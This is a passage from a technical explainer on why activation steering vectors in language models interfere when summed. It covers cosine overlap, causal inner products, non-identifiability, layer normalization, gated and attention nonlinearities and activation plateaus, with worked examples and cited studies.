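| Conscientiousness and extraversion | 0.036 | 1.04 | 1.44 |
| Agreeableness and neuroticism | −0.554 | 0.45 | 0.94 |

When we add more than two vectors, the sum's component along each one is 1 plus that vector's cosines with all the others. The sum of all five has a component of 1.91 along openness and −0.90 along neuroticism, so it pushes away from neuroticism even though it includes the neuroticism vector. The reversed effect on opposition to immigration in Llama 2 could have arisen in the same way.

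Unequal lengths make cancellation worse for the shorter vector. If $b$ is $n$ times as long as $a$ and their cosine is $c$, the component of $a + b$ along $a$ is $1 + nc$ times the length of $a$. For a cosine of −0.4 and a length ratio of 3, that factor is −0.2. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the lengths of trait vectors vary a lot between layers and that the trait with the longest vector changes with depth. The same coefficients can therefore favor one trait at an early layer and another at a later one.

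If overlap were the only problem, choosing different strengths would fix it. To get one unit of both behaviors, multiply each vector by $1/(1+c)$, which is 0.67 at $c = 0.5$ and 10 at $c = -0.9$. To get one unit of $a$ and none of $b$, add

$$\frac{a - c\,b}{1 - c^2}$$

At a cosine of 0.87, this correction adds 4.1 units of $a$ and subtracts 3.6 units of $b$, and the result is twice as long as $a$. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) applies a similar correction. The method transforms the activations so that overlapping steering vectors become perpendicular, changes each behavior's coordinate separately, and transforms the result back. One of the paper's pairs, coordination and power, had a correlation of 0.87.

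### Many small overlaps

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude. Many 7- and 8-billion-parameter models have activations with 4,096 dimensions, which gives 1/64, or about 0.016. The superposition that Elhage and colleagues described in 2022 relies on overlaps this small.

Suppose we add ten random vectors of length 1 and look at an eleventh direction. Each vector shifts the activation along that direction by about 0.016, in a random sense, so the shifts partly cancel and their total grows with the square root of the number of vectors:

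$$\frac{\sqrt{10}}{64} \approx 0.05$$

Adding ten random vectors produces 5 percent of a full push along an eleventh direction, and adding a hundred produces 16 percent. If steering vectors were like random directions, overlap would be negligible when adding a handful of them.

The ten cosines between the Big Five vectors average 0.39 in absolute value, about 25 times what random directions would give. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) attributes this kind of overlap to correlations in the training data. The difference-of-means method can also add overlap if traits are correlated in its own examples. Suppose openness and extraversion have perpendicular directions of length 1 inside the model, but 80 percent of the open examples are also outgoing, compared with 30 percent of the closed ones. The computed openness vector then contains half a unit of extraversion,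 and its cosine with the extraversion direction is 0.45.

Activations also vary much more along some directions than others. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) recorded activations from Llama-3.1-8B on 200 prompts and counted the directions along which the activations varied by more than a small threshold. They found between 57 and 63, depending on the layer, out of 4,096. Random directions within a 59-dimensional space have cosines of about 0.13, and adding unit vectors along ten of them would shift the activation along an eleventh by about 0.41. The true number of useful directions is probably higher, since 200 prompts can reveal at most 199. Still, steering vectors are differences between average activations, so they lie in the same small part of the space, where directions overlap more.

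The signs of the overlaps also matter. Adding ten unit vectors that each have a cosine of +0.1 with an eleventh direction shifts the activation by one unit along that direction, because nothing cancels. This could easily happen if the method used to make the vectors gives them all some of the same irrelevant content.

### Which angle counts

The $1+c$ rule measures a behavior by the component along that behavior's steering vector. If later layers read the behavior along a different direction, the cosine between two steering vectors can be misleading.

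For small pushes, two steering vectors can be summed without interference if each is perpendicular to the direction along which the model reads the *other* behavior. Suppose later layers read behavior A along (1, 0) and behavior B along (1, 1). The steering vector $a$ = (1, −1) raises the reading for A by 1 and leaves B unchanged, while $b$ = (0, 1) raises only the reading for B, also by 1. Their sum, (1, 0), raises both readings by 1. The cosine between $a$ and $b$ is −0.71, so the $1+c$ rule wrongly predicts that most of both effects will disappear.

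Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked this out for the last step of a language model. There the probability of word $y$ after context $x$ depends on a dot product between a context vector $\lambda(x)$ and a word vector $\gamma(y)$:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\right)$$

They define a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same. Changing male to female turns "king" into "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word can't switch to both French and Russian at once.

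Each concept $W$ can have two directions. Its word direction $\bar\gamma_W$ runs from "king" to "queen" and is the same for every such pair. Its context direction $\bar\lambda_W$ runs from "He is the monarch of England" to "She is the monarch of England", and changes the odds of $W$ without changing those of any separable concept. If both directions exist, then for any separable concept $Z$ that has a word direction,

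$$\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

Adding the context direction for gender makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting the choice between "king" and "roi". Adding the context directions for gender and French together changes each concept by as much as adding its direction alone would. In the model's last step, the log-odds between two words are linear in the context vector $\lambda$, so the effects of any two vectors add, whether or not their concepts are separable. Separability ensures that adding the direction for one concept doesn't also change the other.

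We can't use ordinary angles to determine which concepts are separable. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every context vector by the transpose of $A$'s inverse, their dot products and the resulting probabilities stay the same, but the angles can change. In the example with A and B, such a matrix can turn the reading directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, into (1, 0) and (0, 1). Training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't favor one set of angles over the other.

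Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product as one under which the word directions of separable concepts are perpendicular. To estimate it, they assume that the values of separable concepts are independent in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, learning that the word is French should say little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They also assume that there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions. The inner product they use is then

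$$\langle\bar\gamma,\bar\gamma'\rangle_C = \bar\gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma'$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of all the word vectors. This formula involves a choice, because the assumptions leave one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and say that they have no principle for picking a unique value.

If words in the two-dimensional example vary independently by one unit along each reading direction, then

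$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying (1, 0) by this matrix gives the steering vector $a$ = (1, −1), and multiplying (1, 1) gives the steering vector $b$ = (0, 1). Park and colleagues prove the general result that, under their assumptions, a causal inner product converts the direction for reading a concept into the direction for steering it.

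The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. According to Lee and colleagues, the experiments showed that the directions for concepts such as gender, English-to-French and country-to-capital are perpendicular under this inner product when the concepts are separable. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the pattern is not specific to separable concepts, and that perpendicular directions "occur practically everywhere, even at places they should not". This objection is serious because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. An inner product near zero is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are separable, while a large one is stronger evidence that they aren't.

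The theory is also hard to apply to the behaviors that people want to steer. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a concept such as truthfulness doesn't correspond to particular pairs of words, and that one pair can fit several concepts. Conciseness has the same problem. The theory covers only the final activation, whereas most steering happens in middle layers. Kang and colleagues use ordinary cosines when they conjecture that nearly perpendicular vectors compose well, but this theory doesn't justify relying on those cosines.

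### Broad and narrow concepts

Some pairs of concepts can't be separable because one includes the other. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to such pairs in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They argue that the vector for a broad concept, such as "animal", is perpendicular to the step from it to a narrower one, such as "mammal". For example, if "animal" were (2, 0) and "mammal" were (2, 1), the step between them would be (0, 1).

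If the same holds for steering vectors, adding a broad behavior to a narrow one counts the broad one twice. The sum of "animal" and "mammal" is (4, 1), which doubles the push toward animals but doesn't increase the push toward mammals over other animals. Adding only the step (0, 1) to the broad vector would avoid this.

In the theory, alternatives within a category, such as mammal, bird and fish, are the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent). The midpoint between two corners doesn't represent an animal that is both. Park and colleagues tested the theory in Gemma on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The objection from LessWrong also applies to these results.

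### Different vectors with the same effect

The cosine between two steering vectors would still be informative if each behavior had only one vector that produced it. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that it doesn't. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies, produces the same outputs for all prompts and strengths. For small pushes, the change in the logits is $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of slopes. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then

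$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, and $v$ is not identifiable.

The cosine between two vectors is an unreliable guide to whether they can be summed. Suppose later layers ignore the third number in each activation. The perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) then have the same effects as (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, −3), respectively, although the second pair has a cosine of −0.9. Both pairs sum to (1, 1, 0), so adding the second pair preserves the effects just as well.

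The algebra is sound, but $J$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the proof covers all prompts only if the same vector $v_0$ has no effect on the model's output ($Jv_0 = 0$) for every one of them. The model also has far more logits than dimensions, so there may be no exact solution even for a single prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice many directions come close. Their main evidence is that activations vary along only a small number of directions, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown that the other directions have no effect on the output.

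They then added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Classifiers scored the models' text for each trait. Adding the random vector changed the scores by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

The perpendicular vectors do change the logits, even if the trait classifiers don't detect them. In this test, the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector. In Qwen, the formality vector moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the perpendicular vector had slightly more effect than the steering vector (118.2 versus 113.1).

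Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits 27 to 53 percent less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. However, replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length is a change $\sqrt2$ times as long as adding the second vector. If a model were equally sensitive to all directions, adding would therefore change the logits about 0.71 times as much as replacing. Qwen's ratios are 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's are lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, but its steering vectors move the logits more than random directions do, which lowers the ratio.

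In another test, they compared each difference-of-means vector with the direction along which the same activations varied most. The cosines ranged from −0.54, for sentiment in Llama, to 0.32, yet the two vectors' trait scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two vectors with very little effect would also produce similar scores, so this comparison needs the unsteered scores as well.

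Good evidence supports the more modest conclusion that many different vectors can produce the same score on one trait. Those vectors may still differ in how they affect other features of the text. This is a problem when vectors are summed, because a vector that looks fine when scored on its own trait can still disturb the second behavior.

### Vectors that average over disagreement

Some steering vectors combine poorly with any other vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for signs of unreliability in the activations used to build a vector. The experiments covered 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat, each with 250 two-choice questions for building the vector and 500 for testing it. Steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3 to 50 percent depending on the behavior.

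Braun tested two predictors. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation differences for individual questions. Separability measures how far apart the activations for the two kinds of answer lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean positions for answers with and without the behavior, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are the corresponding variances. Both predictors correlated significantly with larger steering effects and with fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

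A steering vector can look stable even when the differences behind it barely agree. Suppose the differences for individual questions have equal lengths and an average cosine of only 0.04 with each other. Two vectors built from separate sets of $N$ questions then have a cosine of

$$\frac{0.04N}{1 + 0.04(N-1)}$$

which is 0.91 for 250 questions. So getting nearly the same vector twice doesn't show that the behavior has one direction. Consistent with this, most of Braun's vectors had nearly settled after 100 questions, although many of them steered unreliably.

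Better prompts didn't solve the problem. Vectors built from seven types of prompts pointed in different directions, but tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. Braun concludes that the unreliable behaviors have nonlinear representations that one direction can't approximate well. That may be right, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one model. The same correlations could appear if the model barely represents those behaviors.

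Trained linear classifiers could still separate the two kinds of answers for the less steerable behaviors. This doesn't show that those behaviors have a good direction, because Braun used 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, where a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, even groups assigned at random.

### Features that curve

The circle of weekdays is the standard example of a feature that needs more than one direction. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) credits the finding to Engels and colleagues. If the days are evenly spaced, each step to the next day points 51 degrees away from the previous step. The step from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine of −0.90 with the step from Thursday to Friday, although both mean "one day later". Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday gives a point well outside the circle that is still closest to Thursday and slightly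 shifted toward Wednesday. The average of all seven steps is zero, so a difference-of-means vector for "one day later" would be zero.

It isn't clear that behaviors such as power seeking have this kind of structure. To test this, Raval and colleagues trained networks that compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them. They then measured the ratio of the shortest path between two activations within the learned surface to the straight-line distance between their compressed coordinates. In a flat space that the compression doesn't stretch, this ratio would be 1. Many of the ratios were far above 1, and their distribution differed between behaviors.

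They interpret this as evidence against a linear geometry, but the two distances have different units because they measure the path length in the original activation space and the straight line in the compressed coordinates. If the compression shrinks all distances by a factor of five, the ratio of path length to straight-line distance is 5 even in a flat space. Their method also lengthens paths through regions where the trained networks disagree, which could raise the ratio further.

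Their steering results are more persuasive. Curveball steering maps activations into a space that includes products of their coordinates, takes a straight step there, and maps the result back, which traces a curve through the original space. It generally outperformed straight steering in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. On artificial data with known curvature, its advantage was largest when the curvature was high.

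Curved steps are harder to combine than vectors. The direction of each step depends on where it starts, so taking two steps in a different order can give a different result. The method also learns a separate mapping for each behavior, so it provides no shared space in which to add the steps.

### Perpendicular vectors that still affect each other

If overlap were the whole problem, making the vectors perpendicular would solve it. Bhandari and colleagues tested this with Big Five vectors in Llama-3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They removed the overlap in several ways. The strictest stacks the five vectors, scaled to length 1, as the rows of a matrix $D$ and computes

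$$D' = (DD^\top)^{-1/2}D$$

The rows of $D'$ are perpendicular, with remaining cosines below $10^{-8}$. No trait gets priority, unlike in methods that correct one vector after another.

They then steered with one vector at a time, in both directions, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The table gives the rating with the vector added minus the rating with it subtracted, for the perpendicular vectors in Llama-3-8B.

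| Vector | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Openness | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.67 | −3.11 | 2.89 | 2.44 | 2.78 |
| Neuroticism | −3.13 | 3.25 | −1.38 | −1.63 | −2.50 |
| Openness | 2.70 | −3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 1.90 |
| Extraversion | 1.25 | −2.50 | 1.88 | 3.00 | −0.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.56 | −2.00 | 1.44 | −1.11 | 2.89 |

The openness vector changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. The largest side effect averaged 3.1 points across the five vectors before the correction and 2.9 after it. The answers were also less fluent than those in the study that introduced the steering method.

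Bhandari and colleagues didn't add any of the vectors together, but we can predict the result from the table. If the effects were additive, the sum of the agreeableness and neuroticism vectors would change agreeableness by 3.67 − 3.13 = 0.54 points and neuroticism by 3.25 − 3.11 = 0.14. The effects would nearly cancel for both traits, even though the vectors are exactly perpendicular and the $1+c$ rule predicts a full unit of each behavior.

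Trait scores may stay related after the vectors are made perpendicular for several reasons. A vector can be perpendicular to the neuroticism vector and still have a large component along the direction that later layers use for neuroticism. The correction also changed the vectors only modestly, leaving 83 to 94 percent of their original signal by the researchers' measure. Nonlinear layers can also make perpendicular vectors interact. Finally, the behaviors themselves may overlap. A warm, curious answer sounds open, outgoing, agreeable and not anxious, so a judge would give related scores even if the vectors were independent.

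*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits related to acting as an agent, such as autonomy and persistence. No two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, but they still affected each other's target behaviors. The paper describes the vectors as different pushes that lead to the same overall behavior.

Separate directions sometimes have separate effects. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared directions that change how a model describes its attitude to risk with directions that change its choices. The behavioral directions kept 92 to 97 percent of their effect on choices after the self-description directions were removed from them.

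Reducing overlap may also help when summing personality vectors. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), simply adding independently trained vectors made the text break down before the personality changed much. Vectors trained one after another overlapped far less and combined better. But sequential training can change more than the angles between vectors, so it isn't clear that the smaller overlap caused the improvement.

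A table of effects like the one from Llama-3-8B is therefore better for predicting the effect of a sum than a table of cosines, because it includes side effects whatever their cause. One can also use it to choose strengths, as long as the effects add. For example, raising both agreeableness and neuroticism by 2 points on the table's scale would require about 5.8 times the tested strength of the agreeableness vector and 6.2 times that of the neuroticism vector. The effects are unlikely to stay additive at those strengths.

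## What normalization and nonlinear layers do to a sum

Making the Big Five vectors exactly perpendicular barely reduced their side effects, and those experiments used only one vector at a time. When two vectors are added, one can also change what the other does, because the layers after the addition are nonlinear. This can happen even if the two are perpendicular and neither has side effects of its own.

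### The interaction between two small vectors

Let $g$ be the log-odds of some answer and $H$ its symmetric matrix of second derivatives. For a short push $v$, the main term that the first-order approximation leaves out is $\tfrac12 v^\top H v$. Setting $v = a + b$ splits it into three parts:

$$\tfrac12(a+b)^\top H(a+b) = \tfrac12 a^\top Ha + \tfrac12 b^\top Hb + a^\top Hb$$

The first two parts belong to the separate effects of $a$ and $b$, as do the gradient terms. Subtracting the separate effects leaves only the third part:

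$$I \approx a^\top H b$$

The dot product $a\cdot b$ doesn't appear here, and a pair can have a dot product of zero and still interact. Take $g(x, y) = xy$, starting from (0, 0). The vectors $a$ = (1, 0) and $b$ = (0, 1) are perpendicular. Each alone leaves $g$ at 0, but together they raise it to 1, so the interaction term is 1. The formula gives the same answer:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = 1$$

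Adding $a$ to itself leaves $g$ at 0, so two identical vectors can have no interaction. Perpendicular vectors are guaranteed not to interact at this order only if $H$ is a multiple of the identity matrix or one of the vectors is an eigenvector of $H$, a vector that $H$ only scales.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* uses a matrix of this kind to separate sharp directions, along which the loss curves strongly, from flat ones. A steering vector made only of flat directions would interact weakly with any other short vector. At 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions the full matrix is too expensive to compute, so the study estimates its extreme eigenvectors from differences between gradients. The same trick works for a particular pair of steering vectors:

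$$Hb \approx \frac{\nabla g(h+\varepsilon b) - \nabla g(h-\varepsilon b)}{2\varepsilon}$$

Two gradients per vector are enough to calculate its interaction with every other vector on a given prompt. For the 36 style vectors that Subbiah and colleagues built, 72 gradients per prompt would cover all 630 pairs. The results should be kept separate for each prompt, because interactions with opposite signs can cancel when $H$ is averaged over prompts. The results would hold only for short vectors.

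### Two vectors share a fixed length

Layer normalization makes added vectors interact. RMSNorm divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Before that multiplication, the result always has the same length, so adding a vector that lengthens the activation shrinks the contribution of everything already in it.

Suppose an activation contains a context component of length 10, which represents the prompt. We add one or two steering vectors of equal length, perpendicular to the context and to each other. The table gives each component's share, meaning its length after we rescale the whole activation to length 1.

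| Length of each vector | Vector's share, alone | Vector's share, with both | Kept | Context's share, one vector | Context's share, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 91% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 75% | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 71% | 0.10 | 0.07 |

As the two vectors get longer, the fraction of its share that each one keeps falls toward $1/\sqrt2$, or 71 percent. For $n$ very long vectors the fraction is $1/\sqrt n$, so each of four vectors keeps half its share. The context shrinks too, which may well be the more serious loss, since the next block still needs the information about what the user asked. In the extreme case, the large-strength limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, nothing of the prompt remains.

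When two vectors differ in length, the shorter one loses more of its share in normalization. If their lengths are 5 and 20, the shorter one keeps only 49 percent and the longer one keeps 98 percent. This is one way a behavior can drown out another even if their vectors don't overlap.

The loss is tiny for short vectors, and at length 1 each keeps 99.5 percent of its share. In this example $a^\top Hb$ is zero for either vector's share, because adding $-b$ lengthens the activation as much as adding $b$. The loss comes from higher-order terms. The interaction is stronger if $b$ lies along the context. A $b$ of length 5 that lengthens the context from 10 to 15 cuts the share of a perpendicular $a$ of length 5 from 0.45 to 0.32. If $b$ shortens the context to 5, the share of $a$ rises to 0.71.

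In most models, normalization changes what each block reads but not the residual stream, so both steering vectors reach the next layer at full length. If later outputs lengthen the rest of the stream, each vector makes up a smaller share of the normalized input, which weakens both the steering and the interference between the vectors. For example, if the rest of the stream grows to length 40, two vectors of length 5, orthogonal to it and to each other, each have a share of about 0.12. That is 99 percent of the share each would have if added alone.

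### Angle and length

If blocks receive only a rescaled activation, the activation's direction should carry most of the information about a concept. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment on the raw activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. Rescaling never changed a probe's accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. Probes trained on the lengths alone were 45 to 58 percent accurate, which is close to chance.

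They then controlled the activation's direction and length separately during steering. At every token, they rotated the activation until its cosine with the steering vector reached a target, and multiplied its length by a constant. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text relative to the unsteered model, and the average improvement on the steered behavior.

| Target cosine | Perplexity ratio, length unchanged | Perplexity ratio, 20% longer | Improvement, length unchanged | Improvement, 20% longer |
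|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 points | 4.8 points |

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the length controls stability. But the angle also affects stability more than the length does, since moving the target from 0.5 to 0.7 at unchanged length multiplied perplexity by 19. Length does matter at large angles, but a model with 84 times its normal perplexity is still useless.

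Their explanation is that a longer activation has more room for the rest of the context. This is hard to reconcile with normalization, because lengthening the whole activation by 20 percent gives the next block exactly the same input. However, a longer activation does make the outputs of later blocks smaller relative to the residual stream they are added to, which could help if steering has damaged those outputs.

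When steering adds the same vector to every token, as is more common, restoring each activation's original length afterward made little difference. This is some evidence against Deng's view that excess length is a separate cause of collapse.

Aparin and Gaintseva steered toward one concept at a time, but their results have a worrying implication for two. If an activation has a cosine of 0.5 with each of two perpendicular steering vectors, the share left for everything else is

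$$\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2 - 0.5^2} = 0.71$$

A single vector at a cosine of 0.7 leaves the same share, and it raised perplexity to 84 to 152 times its normal level. A single vector at 0.5 raised it to only 6 to 8 times normal. If the lost context causes the damage, two vectors that each do moderate harm could together ruin the text.

One of their control experiments comes close to testing this. They kept the activation's length and its cosine with the steering vector fixed, and rotated the part perpendicular to the steering vector by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Rotating it toward a concept direction from another dataset raised perplexity by 20 to 23 percent, similar to the 15 to 21 percent for random directions. Rotating it toward the directions along which activations naturally vary most raised perplexity by 32 to 43 percent. So a second, perpendicular push raises perplexity even when the activation's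 component along the first concept's direction is unchanged. The experiment didn't measure whether the second concept appeared in the text.

### A threshold that only the sum crosses

MLP blocks contain thousands of units, each computing a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Suppose a unit outputs nothing until its input exceeds 1, then outputs the excess. Suppose also that its input starts at 0, and that adding either of two perpendicular vectors to the activation raises it by 0.8. Neither vector alone produces any output, but adding both raises the input to 1.6, so the unit outputs 0.6.

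The result depends on where the prompt has already put the unit:

| Input before steering | Effect of $a$ | Effect of $b$ | Effect of both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |

The same pair of vectors can therefore be additive on one prompt and interact strongly on another. A ceiling has the opposite effect. If a unit can't output more than 1 and each vector alone adds 0.8, the pair adds 1 instead of 1.6, so the interaction term is −0.6.

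The formula $a^\top Hb$ does not capture the threshold. The unit's response is flat at an input of 0, so its slope and second derivative are both zero there, and a test with very short vectors would show no effect or interaction. Steering vectors long enough to change behavior can cross many such thresholds.

### Gates and attention multiply

The gated MLP blocks that Adila and colleagues analyzed are a second source of interactions, because they multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry:

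$$W_d\big[\phi(W_g h)\odot W_u h\big]$$

where $\odot$ stands for that multiplication. Each entry is thus the product of a gate $\phi(p)$ and a value $q$. If $a$ changes $p$ and $q$ by $p_a$ and $q_a$, and $b$ changes them by $p_b$ and $q_b$, the second-order interaction in that entry is

$$\phi'(p)\,(p_a q_b + p_b q_a) + \phi''(p)\,q\,p_a p_b$$

The first part appears when one vector changes the gate and the other changes the value. In the earlier example, where 2 × 3 became 3 × 4, the extra 1 would be such an interaction if $a$ had raised the gate and $b$ the value. The interaction matters much more when the gate is closed, because changes $b$ makes to the value have no effect until $a$ opens the gate. The gate and the value use different rows of weights, so $a$ and $b$ can easily be perpendicular. Across thousands of entries, many of these interactions will have opposite signs and partly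 cancel.

Attention multiplies as well. It scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of a query from one and a key from the other. If we add both vectors at every token, the score becomes

$$(q + q_a + q_b)\cdot(k + k_a + k_b)$$

where $q$ and $k$ now stand for the query and key. The products $q_a\cdot k_b$ and $q_b\cdot k_a$ occur only when both vectors are present. If we steer just the last token, its scores with earlier tokens stay linear because their keys don't change. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) make this point in the discussion of *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, and note that only the token's score with itself is then nonlinear.

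A softmax then converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1, and attention multiplies these weights by the tokens' value vectors. So if $a$ changes which tokens receive attention and $b$ changes those tokens' value vectors, the two effects multiply again.

### Plateaus in real models

These mechanisms show that interactions are possible, but not how large they are. Experiments that disturb an activation and record how later layers respond give some idea of their size.

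Early evidence came from Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*. At an early layer of GPT-2 small, they rotated the activation at the last token of a ten-token text toward a random direction, keeping the activation's length fixed. The model's output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial activation with realistic statistics instead, the output changed immediately.

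An activation can stay inside such a plateau when either of two vectors is added alone, but leave it when both are added. For example, if two perpendicular vectors each turn the activation by 32 degrees, their sum turns it by 41 degrees.

Heimersheim and Mendel suggested that the model corrects errors to suppress the slight, constant interference that superposition produces. They also suggested that GPT-2 may just behave strangely on activations unlike those it normally produces. A model trained to give the same answer despite small, irrelevant differences in the text might develop plateaus even without superposition.

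Shinkle and Heimersheim traced where the plateaus come from in GPT-2 Large. They moved gradually between the activations for two texts that differ only in the last token. Some pairs showed no plateau, but for the others, each additional layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the switch between them. When they froze the outputs of the MLP blocks, the plateaus disappeared, while freezing the attention outputs changed little. More MLP units crossed zero at the switch, which fits the threshold example.

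A version of the model without layer normalization had almost the same plateaus, so this nonlinearity does not require normalization. However, researchers made that version by fine-tuning an ordinary GPT-2, and a model trained without normalization from the start might differ.

A made-up function shows how several mild layers can produce a strong interaction. Let $x$ be the fraction of the distance traveled from one activation to another, and let each layer turn $x$ into $3x^2 - 2x^3$. Three layers turn a push of 0.3 into 0.04 and a push of 0.6 into 0.80. Two pushes of 0.3 together therefore have about ten times the sum of their separate effects.

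The mixed pushes that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested show how two vectors combine at the edge of a plateau. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two pushes, each as a fraction of the push at which that direction alone would leave the plateau. They fitted the boundary with

$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

$p$ is 2 if only the overall size of the push matters, and infinite if each direction has its own independent threshold. The median $p$ was 2.30 for 318 pairs of nearly perpendicular difference-of-means directions, compared with 2.02 for random directions.

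They emphasize that 2.30 is above 2, because it suggests that the model treats these directions as special. For sums, it matters more that 2.30 is far from infinity, the value for independent thresholds. At 2.30, two equal pushes leave the plateau together once each reaches 74 percent of its own threshold. The figure would be 71 percent if only the size of the combined push mattered, and 100 percent if the thresholds were independent. The two pushes therefore share most of one threshold, even though they are nearly perpendicular. However, the measurement covers the total change in a late activation, so it doesn't show which behavior changed.

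A plateau may also protect an activation less once an experimenter has altered it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no plateaus around activations assembled from sparse autoencoder features. If adding $a$ moves an activation off its plateau, the side effects of $b$ may no longer fade.

### Layers that absorb a push

The same flatness that makes a sum unpredictable can also remove small errors. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations lie in separate basins, and that successive layers pull a disturbed activation back into one. Steering would then work by moving the activation from one basin to another. If this is right, adding a German vector and a conciseness vector only has to move the activation into the basin for short German answers, if such a basin exists, and later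 layers will correct the remaining error.

Later layers can also remove the effect of steering. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering toward happiness at one layer changed a probe's reading there, but the change disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers made the change last through to the output. *Stories in Space* attributes the disappearance to self-repair. However, the steering vector was the probe's own weights, and good detectors often steer poorly, so the change may have disappeared because later layers make little use of that direction.

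*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found a similar recovery in a diffusion language model, which produces text by refining all of it over many steps. The researchers altered the model's internal estimate of how far the refinement had progressed. When they did this at layer 6, the estimate was almost back to normal in the final blocks, unless they had pushed it to an extreme value.

Absorption doesn't necessarily break additivity. If each layer kept 90 percent of any deviation, 12 percent would remain after 20 layers, and the effects of two vectors would still add. Additivity fails when the fraction kept depends on the deviation's size, as it seems to in *Subliminal Clocks*, where large deviations survived and smaller ones didn't. The model might then absorb each of two deviations alone but not their sum.

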